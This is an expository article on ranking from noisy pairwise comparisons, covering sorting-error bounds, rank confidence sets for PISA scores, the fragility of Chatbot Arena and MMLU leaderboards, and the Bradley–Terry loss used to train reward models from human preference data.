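The judge is 73.1% accurate on neighbouring pairs, so its chance of getting all 19 of them right is 0.731^19, or 0.26% (about 1 in 380). Its accuracy over all 190 pairs is 95.5%, and a test on randomly chosen pairs would give a figure close to that. Applying that figure to the 19 neighbouring pairs would wrongly suggest a 42% chance of getting them all right. The chance that all 190 comparisons are right is about 1 in 13,000.

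### Which mistakes the other comparisons can repair

Ordinary sorting procedures skip any comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones. They still have to compare every pair of items that are adjacent in the correct order, because no other comparisons can settle which of the two comes first. In this example, a procedure that accepts each answer as final therefore has at most a 0.26% chance of producing exactly the correct order.

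Skipping comparisons also lets one mistake put several pairs in the wrong order. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, worked out the effect for quicksort, which picks one item as a pivot, compares all the others with it, splits them into a better and a worse pile, and repeats this within each pile. Suppose items are numbered from best to worst, the pivot is item 12, and the judge wrongly prefers it to item 5. Item 5 goes into the worse pile, beats everything there, and ends up just below item 12. The number of pairs this puts in the wrong order is seven, equal to the difference between the two items' ranks. If errors are rare and equally likely for every pair, quicksort on a long list leaves about twice as many pairs in the wrong order as comparing every pair directly. For 20 items, their formula gives a factor of 1.6, and quicksort needs about 71 comparisons instead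 of 190.

A judge who has compared every pair can use the extra results to catch mistakes. One method is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest results. If items are numbered from best to worst, and item 12 beats item 5 but every other result is right, the true order contradicts one result and any other order contradicts at least two, so the method recovers the true order. It also does so after any other single upset between items three or more places apart. If the only upset is item 7 beating item 5, the results for items 5, 6 and 7 form a cycle, and three different orders contradict one result each, so the method can't choose between them. If the only upset is item 6 beating item 5, the order with those two swapped contradicts no results, so the mistake can't be detected.

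The true order can have the fewest contradictions only if every comparison between neighbours is right, because swapping two wrongly compared neighbours would remove a contradiction. The method succeeds if all 190 comparisons are right. Its chance of finding the exact order is between 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 380.

A simpler method is to rank items by how many comparisons they win. With no mistakes, item 5 wins 15 comparisons and item 6 wins 14. If item 5 loses to item 12, it drops to 14 wins and ties with item 6, while item 12 rises to a tie with item 11. The same mistake put seven pairs in the wrong order under quicksort. Counting can also put A above B when B won the comparison between them, if A did better against everyone else. For two neighbours near the middle of the list, with a coin toss to break ties, counting gets the order right about 76% of the time, compared with 73% for their direct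 comparison. Over the whole list, it leaves about six pairs in the wrong order on average, although 8.5 comparisons were wrong.

In this model the win totals contain all the information about the order that the 190 results provide, so no other method would do better. Even so, recovering the exact order is very unlikely. Twenty items can have 20 different totals only if the totals run from 19 down to 0, which happens only when the results contain no cycles. A correct ranking without ties therefore requires all 190 comparisons to be right.

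### Voting on each pair

If the judge can compare the same pair repeatedly and independently, a majority vote can replace each single comparison. For a 95% chance that all 19 neighbouring pairs are right, each must be right with a probability of 0.95^(1/19), or 99.73%. Taking a majority vote of 31 judgements on each pair gives a 94.5% chance that the whole set is right, and 33 judgements give 95.8%. At 33 per pair, the total is 627 judgements, assuming the judge already knows which items are neighbours.

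Taking a fixed number of votes per pair is wasteful, because most pairs are settled early. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, describe a standard alternative: keep voting until one item is far enough ahead. For neighbours in the example, stopping at a lead of k votes gives an error rate of 1/(1 + e^k), or 0.25% for a lead of six. The better item's lead grows by an average of 0.46 per vote (0.73 minus 0.27), so reaching six takes about 13 votes. All 19 pairs then come out right 95.4% of the time, with well under half the votes that a fixed number would require. For two items six places apart, a single comparison is just as reliable.

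Someone who does not know which items are neighbours could repeat all 190 comparisons and add up each item's wins. About 17 rounds give a 95% chance of the exact order. Taking a separate majority for each pair would need about twice as many rounds, because it ignores how the two items compared with the other items.

### The price of an exact order

How fast does this effort grow with the length of the list? Without errors, sorting n items takes about n log₂ n comparisons, or 10,000 for a list of 1,000. Gu and Xu studied the case in which every comparison, however far apart the items, is independently wrong with the same probability p below one half, and a repeated comparison gives a fresh result. The obvious method is to repeat every comparison about log n times in an ordinary sort, which brings the total to the order of n (log n)². Better methods were already known, and Gu and Xu found the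 exact cost for long lists. To make the chance of any mistake vanish as the list grows, a sorter needs about

(1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))) × n log₂ n

comparisons, and no method can do with fewer. Here I(p) is the information in one answer, measured in bits, which falls from 1 when p is 0 to 0 when p is one half. At an error rate of 10%, the multiplier is 2.28, or about 23,000 comparisons for 1,000 items. The best earlier method had a multiplier of 6.21.

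The formula has two terms because the sorter must both find the right order and confirm it. Singling out one order among all the possible ones takes about n log₂ n bits, and each answer supplies only I(p) of them, which gives the first term. The second term comes from confirming the order of neighbouring items. Even someone who was handed the right order would need to check n − 1 neighbouring pairs with an error rate of about 1/n on each, which takes on the order of log n comparisons per pair. Gu and Xu proved that the two terms must be added, so the larger one alone is not enough. This is because comparisons between distant items supply most of the information needed to find the order but cannot confirm the order of neighbours.

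Their method for reaching the limit divides the work in the same way. It sorts a small random sample of items as markers, then finds roughly where each remaining item belongs among them, tolerating a few misplacements. It uses careful voting only within the short stretches between markers, and finally moves the misplaced items.

A single error rate for all pairs is unrealistic, as the 20 items show. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) lets the error rate differ from pair to pair and does not assume the sorter knows any of the rates. It makes three assumptions.

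- Comparisons are independent.
- There is one true ranking.
- In any pair, the item that ranks higher wins more than half the time.

For each item i, let Δᵢ be the smallest distance between one half and its chance of winning against any other item. Their method finds the exact ranking with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and the number of comparisons is at most a constant times

Σᵢ (1/Δᵢ²) × (log log(1/Δᵢ) + log(n/δ))

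Detecting a lean of Δ away from an even split takes about 1/Δ² votes, because the share of votes that an item wins in m comparisons fluctuates by about 1/√m. The term log(n/δ) appears because roughly n decisions must all be right, so each may fail with a probability of only about δ/n. The small log log term appears because the gaps between items are not known in advance. The method starts with a large guess of an item's gap and tries to insert the item into the sorted part of the list. If the guess was too large, the attempt usually ends in "unsure" rather than a wrong position, and the method tries again with a smaller guess.

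In the 20-item example every Δᵢ is 0.231. If the scores were half a unit apart, each Δᵢ would be 0.122, and the sum would grow about three and a half times. Since the formula adds up the items separately, a close pair increases only its own two terms. If two of the 20 items were only a tenth of a unit apart and the rest kept their Δᵢ of 0.231, those two would account for about 90% of the sum. An older bound, which used the smallest gap on the list for every item, would be about nine times as high.

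Ren and colleagues also proved that, under some mild conditions and one further assumption, no method with the same guarantee can reduce the number of comparisons by more than a constant factor. The assumption is that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this. Adding up the comparisons needed to separate each pair of neighbours would not prove the limit, because a sorter might learn about two neighbours by comparing both with a third item. The proof instead constructs two successively easier problems, in which such indirect comparisons help less and less, and shows that even the easier of the two requires many comparisons.

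Asking the judge to choose the best of several items at once does not help much. If the judge almost never errs, choosing among m items reduces the number of questions by a factor of about log m. But under the many-item version of the Bradley–Terry model, an exact ranking takes as many questions in the worst case as it does with pairs, up to a constant factor.

False answers also slow sorting in a quite different scheme, where the sorter proposes a complete ranking each time and the reply either confirms it or names a pair in the wrong order. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) shows that finding the true order of n items with k false replies takes on the order of n log n + nk proposals, so each false reply adds about n proposals.

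### When the judge repeats the same mistake

Voting works only if each vote is a new chance to be right. A judge who wrongly believes that one city is larger than another will give the same answer the 33rd time as the first. Computer scientists call such errors *persistent*. If all the errors in the 20-item example were persistent, 33 votes on each neighbouring pair would be no more accurate than one, and the chance of getting all 19 right would stay at 0.26%. Even if votes always lean the wrong way on only 1% of neighbouring pairs, and always lean the right way on the other 99%, no number of votes can raise the chance of getting all 19 right above 0.99^19, or 83%.

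Some comparisons cannot be repeated, as when two football teams meet only once in a season. Braverman and Mossel (2007) analysed this case in *Noisy sorting without resampling*. Each pair has one result, which is right with a probability of at least ½ + γ, independently of the others. They point out that one cannot expect to recover the true order of a long list, since there is only "one noisy bit" for telling which of two neighbours is better. But with high probability, the ranking that contradicts the fewest results puts no item more than a constant times log n places from its true position, and the displacements of all n items add up to at most a constant times n. The average displacement therefore stays below a fixed limit, however long the list is.

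The proof starts with a ranking that differs from the true order on k pairs. This ranking can fit the results at least as well as the true order only if half or more of those k comparisons were wrong, which has a probability of at most exp(−2kγ²). The number of wrong rankings with a total displacement of up to cn grows only exponentially in n. When c is large enough, the chance that each one fits the results this well shrinks faster than their number grows, so probably none of them does.

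A similar argument limits how far a single item can end up from its true place. If an item moves m places past others that have stayed roughly where they belong, about half of its m comparisons with them must have been wrong, and the probability of that falls exponentially with m. Among n items, such moves stop occurring once m reaches a multiple of log n. An item could also move far if many others moved with it, but that would break the limit on the total. A later paper, *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009), shows that the most likely order is also close to the truth when the data are whole rankings with random errors.

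No method can improve on these distances by more than a constant factor. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, proved this by exchanging two neighbours. Take any set of results, swap the names of two neighbouring items throughout, and leave the results as they stand. A sorter sees the same data in both cases and must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. The two cases differ only in whether the direct comparison of the two neighbours was right, so one is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the other. Any method therefore puts a given pair of neighbours in the wrong order with a probability of at least

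½ × p/(1 − p)

At an error rate of 10%, the chance that two neighbours end up in the wrong order is at least 5.6%, whatever the sorting method. A list of 1,000 items has 500 separate pairs of neighbours (first and second, third and fourth, and so on), so on average at least 28 pairs are the wrong way round.

The number of steps in Braverman and Mossel's search is a fixed power of n, but Geissmann and colleagues note that the power is far too high for practical use. Their own method takes on the order of n log n steps, as ordinary sorting does, and comes equally close to the true order when all pairs have the same error rate and that rate is below 25%. Persistent errors of this kind still make it impossible to recover the exact order reliably.

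### Counting the pairs in the wrong order

Many users can accept an order that is almost right. The error is usually measured by the *Kendall's tau distance*, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. It is 0 for identical rankings and n(n − 1)/2 for opposite rankings of n items. The total number of places by which items are displaced is always between one and two times this distance. If the items in a list of 1,000 are displaced by an average of two places, at most 2,000 of the 499,500 pairs (0.4%) are in the wrong order, although hardly any item may be in exactly the right position.

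Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how small this distance can be under the Bradley–Terry model. In their model, the scores of n players are roughly evenly spaced with a gap of about β, and a random share p of all pairs play L games each. When β is small but not below about 1/n, the smallest achievable distance depends on the product Lpβ.

- Below 1, the average number of swapped pairs per player is about √(1/(Lpβ)), up to a constant factor. Four times as many games halve the errors.
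- Above 1, the number falls exponentially in Lpβ, so each additional batch of games divides the errors by a similar factor.

With 1,000 players spaced 0.01 apart, all of whom meet, the nature of the ranking task changes at around 100 games per pair. With fewer games, neighbouring players' estimated scores overlap, and the task is like measuring a continuous quantity. With more, it becomes a series of yes-or-no decisions about neighbours. Recovering the exact order takes still more games, because the total number of swapped pairs must fall below one. The average per player must therefore fall below 1/n, which requires Lpβ to grow to a multiple of log n.

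Although detecting a lean of Δ takes about 1/Δ² votes, β is not squared because smaller gaps have two opposing effects. They weaken the signal in proportion to β², but they also give each player more opponents of similar strength, about 1/β of them, and games between close opponents are the most informative. In an example from the paper, four players have scores of 201, 200, 199 and 0, and the top two never meet. Their results against the third player help to separate them, but their results against the fourth don't, since both will win every time. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a method that uses preliminary games to sort the players into leagues of similar strength, then estimates scores mainly from games between close opponents.

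Another way to relax the target is to ignore the order of nearly equal items, accepting any list that places no item above one that beats it more than, say, 55% of the time. Ren and colleagues explain that, if the win probabilities are suitably regular, the number of comparisons needed for a tolerance of ε grows with n/ε² times log(n/δ), however close the closest items are. They suggest running an exact and an approximate method side by side and stopping when either finishes. They give an election decided by a few votes as an example where the exact order is necessary.

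### Finding the top few

Often only the top of the order matters. An employer may want the five best of 20 candidates and not care who came 14th. In the 20-item example, 75 comparisons set a top-five item against one of the other 15, and the judge gets all of them right 43% of the time. When that happens, each top-five item has at least 15 wins and each of the others has at most 14, so counting wins picks the right five even if the order within each group is wrong. The best single item beats all 19 others 60% of the time. These figures are for one round of comparisons, which gives the exact order of all 20 items far less than 1% of the time.

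Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, showed what the difference depends on. They give each item a score equal to its chance of beating a randomly chosen item, and rank the items by counting wins. Pairs meet at random, with r opportunities per pair and a probability p of a comparison at each. To find the top k, only the gap between the scores of the items in places k and k + 1 matters. Counting wins almost certainly succeeds if this gap is at least

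8 × √(log n/(npr))

If the gap can be as small as one seventh of √(log n/(npr)), every method fails at least one time in seven on some sets of items. Ranking the whole list correctly means getting the top k right for every k, so all n − 1 gaps must be large enough.

These constants are conservative. In the 20-item example, the upper condition requires about 3,800 rounds, but about 17 are enough for a 95% chance of getting the whole order right. This is partly because the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 1 in n^14, which is stricter than almost anyone needs. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of comparisons scales; for instance, halving the gap at the boundary requires four times as many comparisons.

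Allowing a few wrong choices makes the task easier again. If up to h of the k chosen items may be wrong, the difficulty depends on the gap between the items ranked k − h and k + h + 1. An employer who can accept one wrong name among the five needs to separate the fourth candidate from the seventh. In the example, these two are three units apart, and the judge compares them correctly 95% of the time, against 73% for the fifth and sixth. The gap is about three times as wide, so the employer needs about a ninth as many comparisons.

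However, counting wins from randomly chosen pairs is a poor way to rank a long list completely. Suppose the better item always wins with the same probability, ½ + γ. The scores of two neighbours then differ by only 2γ/n, because they do equally well against everyone but each other. Under Shah and Wainwright's result, counting wins then takes on the order of n³ log n comparisons, compared with n log n for a sorter who chooses each comparison based on earlier results. Most random pairs are far apart in the ranking, so comparing them doesn't help determine which of two neighbours is better.

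Counting wins has the advantage of not depending on the Bradley–Terry model. Shah and Wainwright tested this method on answers from paid online workers who had compared distances between cities, the pitch of piano notes, and the number of spelling mistakes in texts. The three sets had only 8 to 16 items each, and 17%, 20% and 40% of the comparisons were wrong. Counting wins made fewer mistakes in finding the top quarter of the items than a more elaborate method that assumes the model.

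## Two league tables: school systems and chatbots

The results on sorting start from known scores and give the chance that a judge will get the order wrong. A reader of a published league table instead starts with an order based on estimated scores and has to decide how much of it to believe.

PISA, a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares how well 15-year-olds in different countries do in mathematics, science and reading. Each country tests a sample of its pupils, and the OECD publishes the countries' scores and ranks them. In mathematics in 2018, Poland came fifth among 37 OECD countries with 515.6 points, and Switzerland came sixth with 515.3. A different sample of pupils could easily have reversed that order. The standard errors, which measure the typical size of such sampling errors, are 2.6 points for Poland and 2.9 for Switzerland. The standard error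 of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two figures, because the samples are separate. It comes to 3.9 points, more than ten times the gap.

Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter warned in 1996 that rankings of schools and hospitals can rest on differences too small to trust, and argued that publishers should show the uncertainty. Magne Mogstad and co-authors (2024) developed a general method for showing the uncertainty in ranks. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) turned this method into software in *csranks* and applied it to the 2018 PISA scores. The method gives each country a *rank confidence set*, the range of ranks consistent with the data at a stated level of confidence.

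### Building a rank confidence set

Austria scored 498.9 points. Its true rank is one more than the number of countries with higher true scores, so counting the countries that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse gives a range for its rank.

1. Compare Austria with each of the other 36 countries, and divide each gap by its standard error.
2. Choose a threshold high enough that the chance of even one false verdict among the 36 is at most 5%.
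3. If b countries are clearly better and w are clearly worse, the set runs from b + 1 to 37 − w.

A single test at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. Belgium leads Austria by 9.1 points, or 2.44 standard errors, which would be enough. But a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests raises the threshold to 3.20, so Belgium's lead is no longer large enough to rank it above Austria. Canada's lead over Austria, 13.1 points or 3.45 standard errors, is still significant.

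The csranks software finds its threshold by simulation. It draws random errors for all the countries, records the largest standardised gap that arises by chance, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the value that this largest gap exceeds in only 5% of the draws. It is usually a little lower than Bonferroni's, because all 36 gaps share Austria's sampling error and so tend to be wrong together. A refinement sets aside the comparisons that are already settled and tests the rest against a lower threshold.

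The United Kingdom came 13th, and Chetverikov and colleagues give it a 95% set from 7 to 23 because six countries are clearly better, 14 are clearly worse, and 16 are too close to call. The set can exclude the true rank only if at least one of these verdicts is wrong.

A simple way to estimate the uncertainty in an item's rank is to resample the data many times, rank the items each time, and report the range that contains most of that item's ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tested this method in simulations. When some items were truly equal, the ranges covered the true ranks only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for ranges built from pairwise tests. If five items are exactly equal, any of the five places is a fair rank for each, but the resampled rankings tend to repeat whichever order chance produced in the original sample.

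### One country or the whole table

The UK's set is *marginal*, meaning that the 95% applies to that one country. A British minister who cares only about the UK needs nothing more. A newspaper that prints a marginal set for each of the 37 countries should be prepared for almost two of the sets to miss the true rank, since 37 × 0.05 = 1.85. If the misses were independent, the chance that all 37 sets were right would be 15%.

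*Simultaneous* sets have a 95% chance of all being right. Building them means controlling the chance of any false verdict among all 666 pairs of countries, which raises the Bonferroni threshold from 3.20 to 3.96 standard errors. Canada's lead over Austria, at 3.45, no longer passes. The threshold rises by only a quarter, even though there are more than eighteen times as many tests, because large sampling errors are so rare.

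Germany's simultaneous set runs from rank 7 to rank 24, almost half the table. The sets are much narrower at the bottom. Colombia's contains only rank 37, and Mexico's and Chile's contain two ranks each. Chile leads Colombia by 26 points, nearly seven standard errors, whereas many countries in the middle are only a point or two apart.

A third kind of set contains the countries that could be in the top five. Here it has 12 members: Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden and Switzerland. With 95% confidence, the true top five are all among them. An official who wants to study a top-five school system can rule out 25 countries, but at least seven of the remaining 12 are not in the top five.

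All these sets account only for the errors that the published standard errors measure. They do not show whether the order would change if PISA tested different parts of mathematics.

### First place by two votes

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote, and AI companies follow its results closely. A user types a question, receives answers from two models, and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and sorts the models by score.

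Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Nobody could try every possible group of votes, so they estimated the effect of removing each one. They first fitted the scores to all the data and picked two models with similar scores, one inside the top group and one outside it. For each vote, they estimated how much its removal would change the gap between the two models. They then removed the votes estimated to narrow the gap most, fitted the scores again, and checked whether the models had changed places. This took under three minutes on a laptop-class computer for about 50,000 votes.

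A vote's effect depends largely on how surprising it is. If the fitted scores give a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down in proportion to 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent. The most influential votes are therefore often upsets. Huang and colleagues refit the scores at the end, so every change they report is real, but their shortcut can miss smaller groups of votes that would also work.

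Removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed which model came first. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, had lost to a much weaker model. One user asked how to write Python classes that others could install with pip, and preferred Vicuna-13b's answer. The other asked for challenging C++ projects for a student's CV, and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7b's answer. Without these losses, GPT-4-0125-preview overtook GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two led originally, but GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second, because removing a model's losses can only help it.

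Three votes were enough to change the membership of the top five, and a single vote could change the top ten. The table shows how much data had to be removed to change first place in this and other rankings.

| Ranking | Results removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, users' votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball teams | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
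| Search Arena, users' votes | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by a language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Top men's tennis players | 6 | 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully written questions, each with a follow-up, on which experts, mostly graduate students, compared six models. Claude-v1 moved ahead of GPT-4 only after 92 judgements were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and the better questions made this ranking more robust. The judges' expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly robust when a language model did the judging. The top two models may also have been further apart because only six were compared.

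Close rivals at the top account for much of the fragility. When Huang and colleagues deleted every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals instead of two to change the leader. When they deleted all votes involving the second to fifth models, it took 63. But 63 votes are still only 0.1% of the data, far less than the share for MT-bench.

### What removing votes can show

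The two votes look odd. When Huang and colleagues gave the answers to GPT-5.1, a later language model, it chose the opposite answer both times. It described Vicuna's answer as incomplete and StripedHyena's list as not really about C++. This is weak evidence that the users made a mistake, because a user may have wanted a short answer or already known what the longer one explained. Under the Bradley–Terry model, weaker chatbots should also win sometimes. If a strong chatbot beats a weak one 90% of the time, it should lose about 100 of every 1,000 comparisons, and deleting two of those losses makes the data less representative.

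Worst-case removal can show that a lead is thin, but not that the votes behind it were mistaken. In the basketball results, removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changes the top NBA team, yet nobody thinks the league recorded those 17 results wrongly. Similarly, a candidate who wins an election by one vote would lose if someone removed two of the winning votes, even if every voter had marked the ballot as intended.

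Removing votes at random is closer to testing what would have happened with slightly different voters. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials. The leader on Chatbot Arena kept first place in 77 of them. When they removed only 0.1%, the leader kept first place in 97% of trials. In all the other rankings in the table, the leader survived every random removal of 1%. Deleting selected results could overturn those leads, but random removal on this scale did not. One GPT-4 version's lead over the other was fragile under both tests, so it would have been best to treat them as tied.

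Allowing ties does not fully remove the fragility. Chatbot Arena also reported ranks in which models could share a place if the confidence intervals for their scores overlapped. Under that rule, removing 29 votes, or 0.05% of the data, was enough to change which models ranked first. Any rule for declaring ties has a cutoff, and removing a few votes can push a nearby model across it.

A small lead also makes manipulation easier. Huang and colleagues cite Min and co-authors, who found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

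### How Arena reports uncertainty

The GPT-4 versions in that experiment date from 2023 and early 2024, and much stronger models have long since replaced them. The site, now called Arena, has also changed how it presents its table. On 14 November 2025, when it was still called LMArena, it introduced two figures for each model in a post on its *ranking method*. The *raw rank* is the model's place when all models are sorted by score, with no ties. The *rank spread* is the range from the best to the worst rank the model could have, given the confidence intervals of all the scores. A rival counts as better only if its whole interval lies above the model's.

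This rule is strict for a single pair but does not adjust for the number of pairs. If two models have 95% intervals of equal width, the intervals fail to overlap only when the gap is at least 2.77 times its standard error, well above the 1.96 that a single test requires. But 45 models form 990 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about five or six pairs would still have intervals that did not overlap.

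Neuhof and Benjamini compared Arena's spreads with marginal rank confidence sets for 45 models, using a release of about 140,000 votes on models from around mid-2025. The two ranges were identical for about half the models, and the confidence sets were wider for nearly all the rest. The top of the table looked like this.

| Model | Raw rank | 95% rank confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 |
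| o3 | 2 | 2–7 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 2–7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May preview) | 4 | 2–8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 5 | 2–8 |
| Grok 3 (preview) | 6 | 2–8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 7 | 2–8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 4–8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, and was the only one of the 45 models with a single possible rank. The order of the next seven was largely unresolved. GPT-4.1 was 12th, with possible ranks from 9 to 20. The leaders have changed since then. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many later additions, including Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, and the number of unresolved places changes as models and votes are added.

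Even a clear lead may be small. On Arena's scale, as in chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Gemini 2.5 Pro led o3 by 44 points, which implies that users would prefer it about 56% of the time. The 19-point gap between the second and eighth models implies that users would prefer the second about 53% of the time. Someone choosing between those two might reasonably choose on price or speed.

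### The same exam or another one

More data can settle a ranking, but only for what the data measure. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests language models with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed 15 models' answers to 100 questions in each subject, each worded in 100 different ways.

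They first treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, giving 570,000 observations per model. Each of the 15 models then had only one possible rank. Next they averaged each model's results within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as a sample from a wider range of possible subjects. The models' possible ranks now overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

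Both analyses give the same average scores and the same gaps between models, and only the standard errors differ. Suppose one model leads another by one percentage point on average, and its lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of five points. With 57 subjects, the standard error is 5/√57, or 0.66 points, so the lead is only 1.5 standard errors. If the standard deviation across the 570,000 individual observations is 60 points, the standard error is 60/√570,000, or 0.08 points, which makes the same lead look overwhelming, at more than 12 standard errors.

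The larger analysis shows which model did best on this exam, but it is a poor guide to an exam with other subjects, and it treats 100 wordings of one question as independent evidence. Anyone who uses MMLU as a guide to general knowledge wants to know how the models would do on other subjects, so the wider sets are more relevant. Even these can only approximate what a new exam would show, because MMLU's makers chose its subjects rather than drawing them at random from a list of all subjects.

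The wording of the questions mattered much less. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated the 100 wordings as the sample and kept the subjects fixed, the ranks again looked almost certain. A random selection of 57 wordings gave consistent results, so this was not simply because there were more wordings than subjects. When single subjects were examined, the models fell into several distinct groups in clinical knowledge, but nearly all of them were indistinguishable in virology.

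A very precise ranking can also separate models whose differences do not matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest fixing a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and counting one model as better only if the data show that its lead exceeds the margin. This widens the rank sets, but the remaining distinctions are large enough to affect a choice.

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini also estimate where a model would rank on a subject it has not been tested on. They compute a rank set for each observed subject, then form a range from a low value among the sets' lower ends and a high value among their upper ends. A confidence set shrinks as the number of questions grows, but this prediction range may not, because a model that is good at law and poor at algebra will still rank differently across subjects, however precisely anyone measures it. On MMLU, ranks varied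 from subject to subject for every model except Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Arena's overall table has a similar limitation, because one score per model cannot show that model A is better at programming and model B at poetry. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) therefore let each model's Bradley–Terry score depend on the user's request, or *prompt*. Each model has a base score and an adjustment for each of ten tags, such as code, mathematics or creative writing. They estimated these scores from the release of about 140,000 Arena votes and computed rank sets for ten models.

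Grok-4 ranked first for prompts tagged only "specificity", meaning detailed and precise requests, and its 95% set contained no other rank. But it ranked ninth for prompts tagged only "problem solving", with a set from 6 to 10. An overall rank would be misleading for both purposes. Most of the other sets were wide, and eight of the ten models could have been first under "problem solving".

The striking results need some caution. Ten models and ten tags make 100 marginal sets, of which up to five can be expected to miss the true rank, and readers naturally notice the most extreme ones. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that marginal sets do not support conclusions about items a reader picks after seeing the ranking. Many prompts also carry several tags, so the rank for a prompt with just one tag depends partly on the assumption that the adjustments add up.

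In an older set of votes on five models, Avelar Menendez and colleagues let the scores vary with prompt length. The rank sets widened as prompts grew longer. For extremely long prompts they ran from 1 to 5, so no rank could be ruled out for any model. A ranking by estimated score alone would still have put the five models in order.

### Certifying the top few

Dividing the votes among many kinds of task leaves fewer for each. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) address this by sharing information between tasks. Instead of an exact rank, they give each model one of three verdicts for a chosen k.

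- If its worst possible rank is k or better, the model is certified as being in the top k.
- If its best possible rank is worse than k, it is certified as being outside.
- Otherwise its membership is unresolved.

The PISA sets can be used in the same way. The UK's set covers ranks 7 to 23, so the UK is outside the top five but may or may not be in the top ten.

Li and colleagues share information between tasks by assuming that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences between models across tasks. A model's results in mathematics then help to estimate its score in coding. They tested this on 81,150 Arena votes covering 30 models and ten kinds of task, and tried to settle whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top ten for all ten tasks at once. They settled 61% of the cases when they fitted each task separately and 87% when they shared information. With only a fifth of the votes,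 these figures fell to 4% and 22%.

Sharing information across tasks helps most when votes are scarce. Li and colleagues had no independent record of the true ranks, so they compared their results with a ranking fitted separately for each task to all the votes. With half of the votes available, separate fits identified the top ten slightly more accurately than sharing did. Sharing could also hide a model's unusual weakness at one task, because its good results on other tasks would pull the estimate up.

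Top-k verdicts can be useful even when the order within the top k is unsettled. In the table of mid-2025 models, none of the first eight had a worst possible rank below eighth, so each was certified as in the top eight at its own 95% level, although the order of seven of them was largely open. Someone who needs one good general model can choose any of the eight on price or speed, and needs only the verdict on that model to be right. If the choice depends on comparing all eight, it requires simultaneous confidence sets rather than marginal ones.

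## Human preference data used to train language models

Companies collect pairwise comparisons to train chatbots as well as to rank them. Nobody can write complete rules for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. *Preference data* are records of these choices. Arena gathers thousands of votes on each chatbot, whereas a pair of answers in a training set often gets only one judgement. Models trained on these judgements improve even though many of the judgements are mistaken and some pairs have no right judgement.

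### From comparisons to a reward model

Most later work follows the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate them.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers. OpenAI then trained a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score, to agree with these rankings.
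3. The language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair, let d be the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, and let σ(d) be the Bradley–Terry chance of winning with that lead. The reward model's loss on the pair is

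−log σ(d)

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

A reward model computes a score from an answer's text, whereas a league table gives each chatbot its own score. The reward model can therefore score answers that nobody has compared, and each training pair also affects the scores of similar answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model but relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

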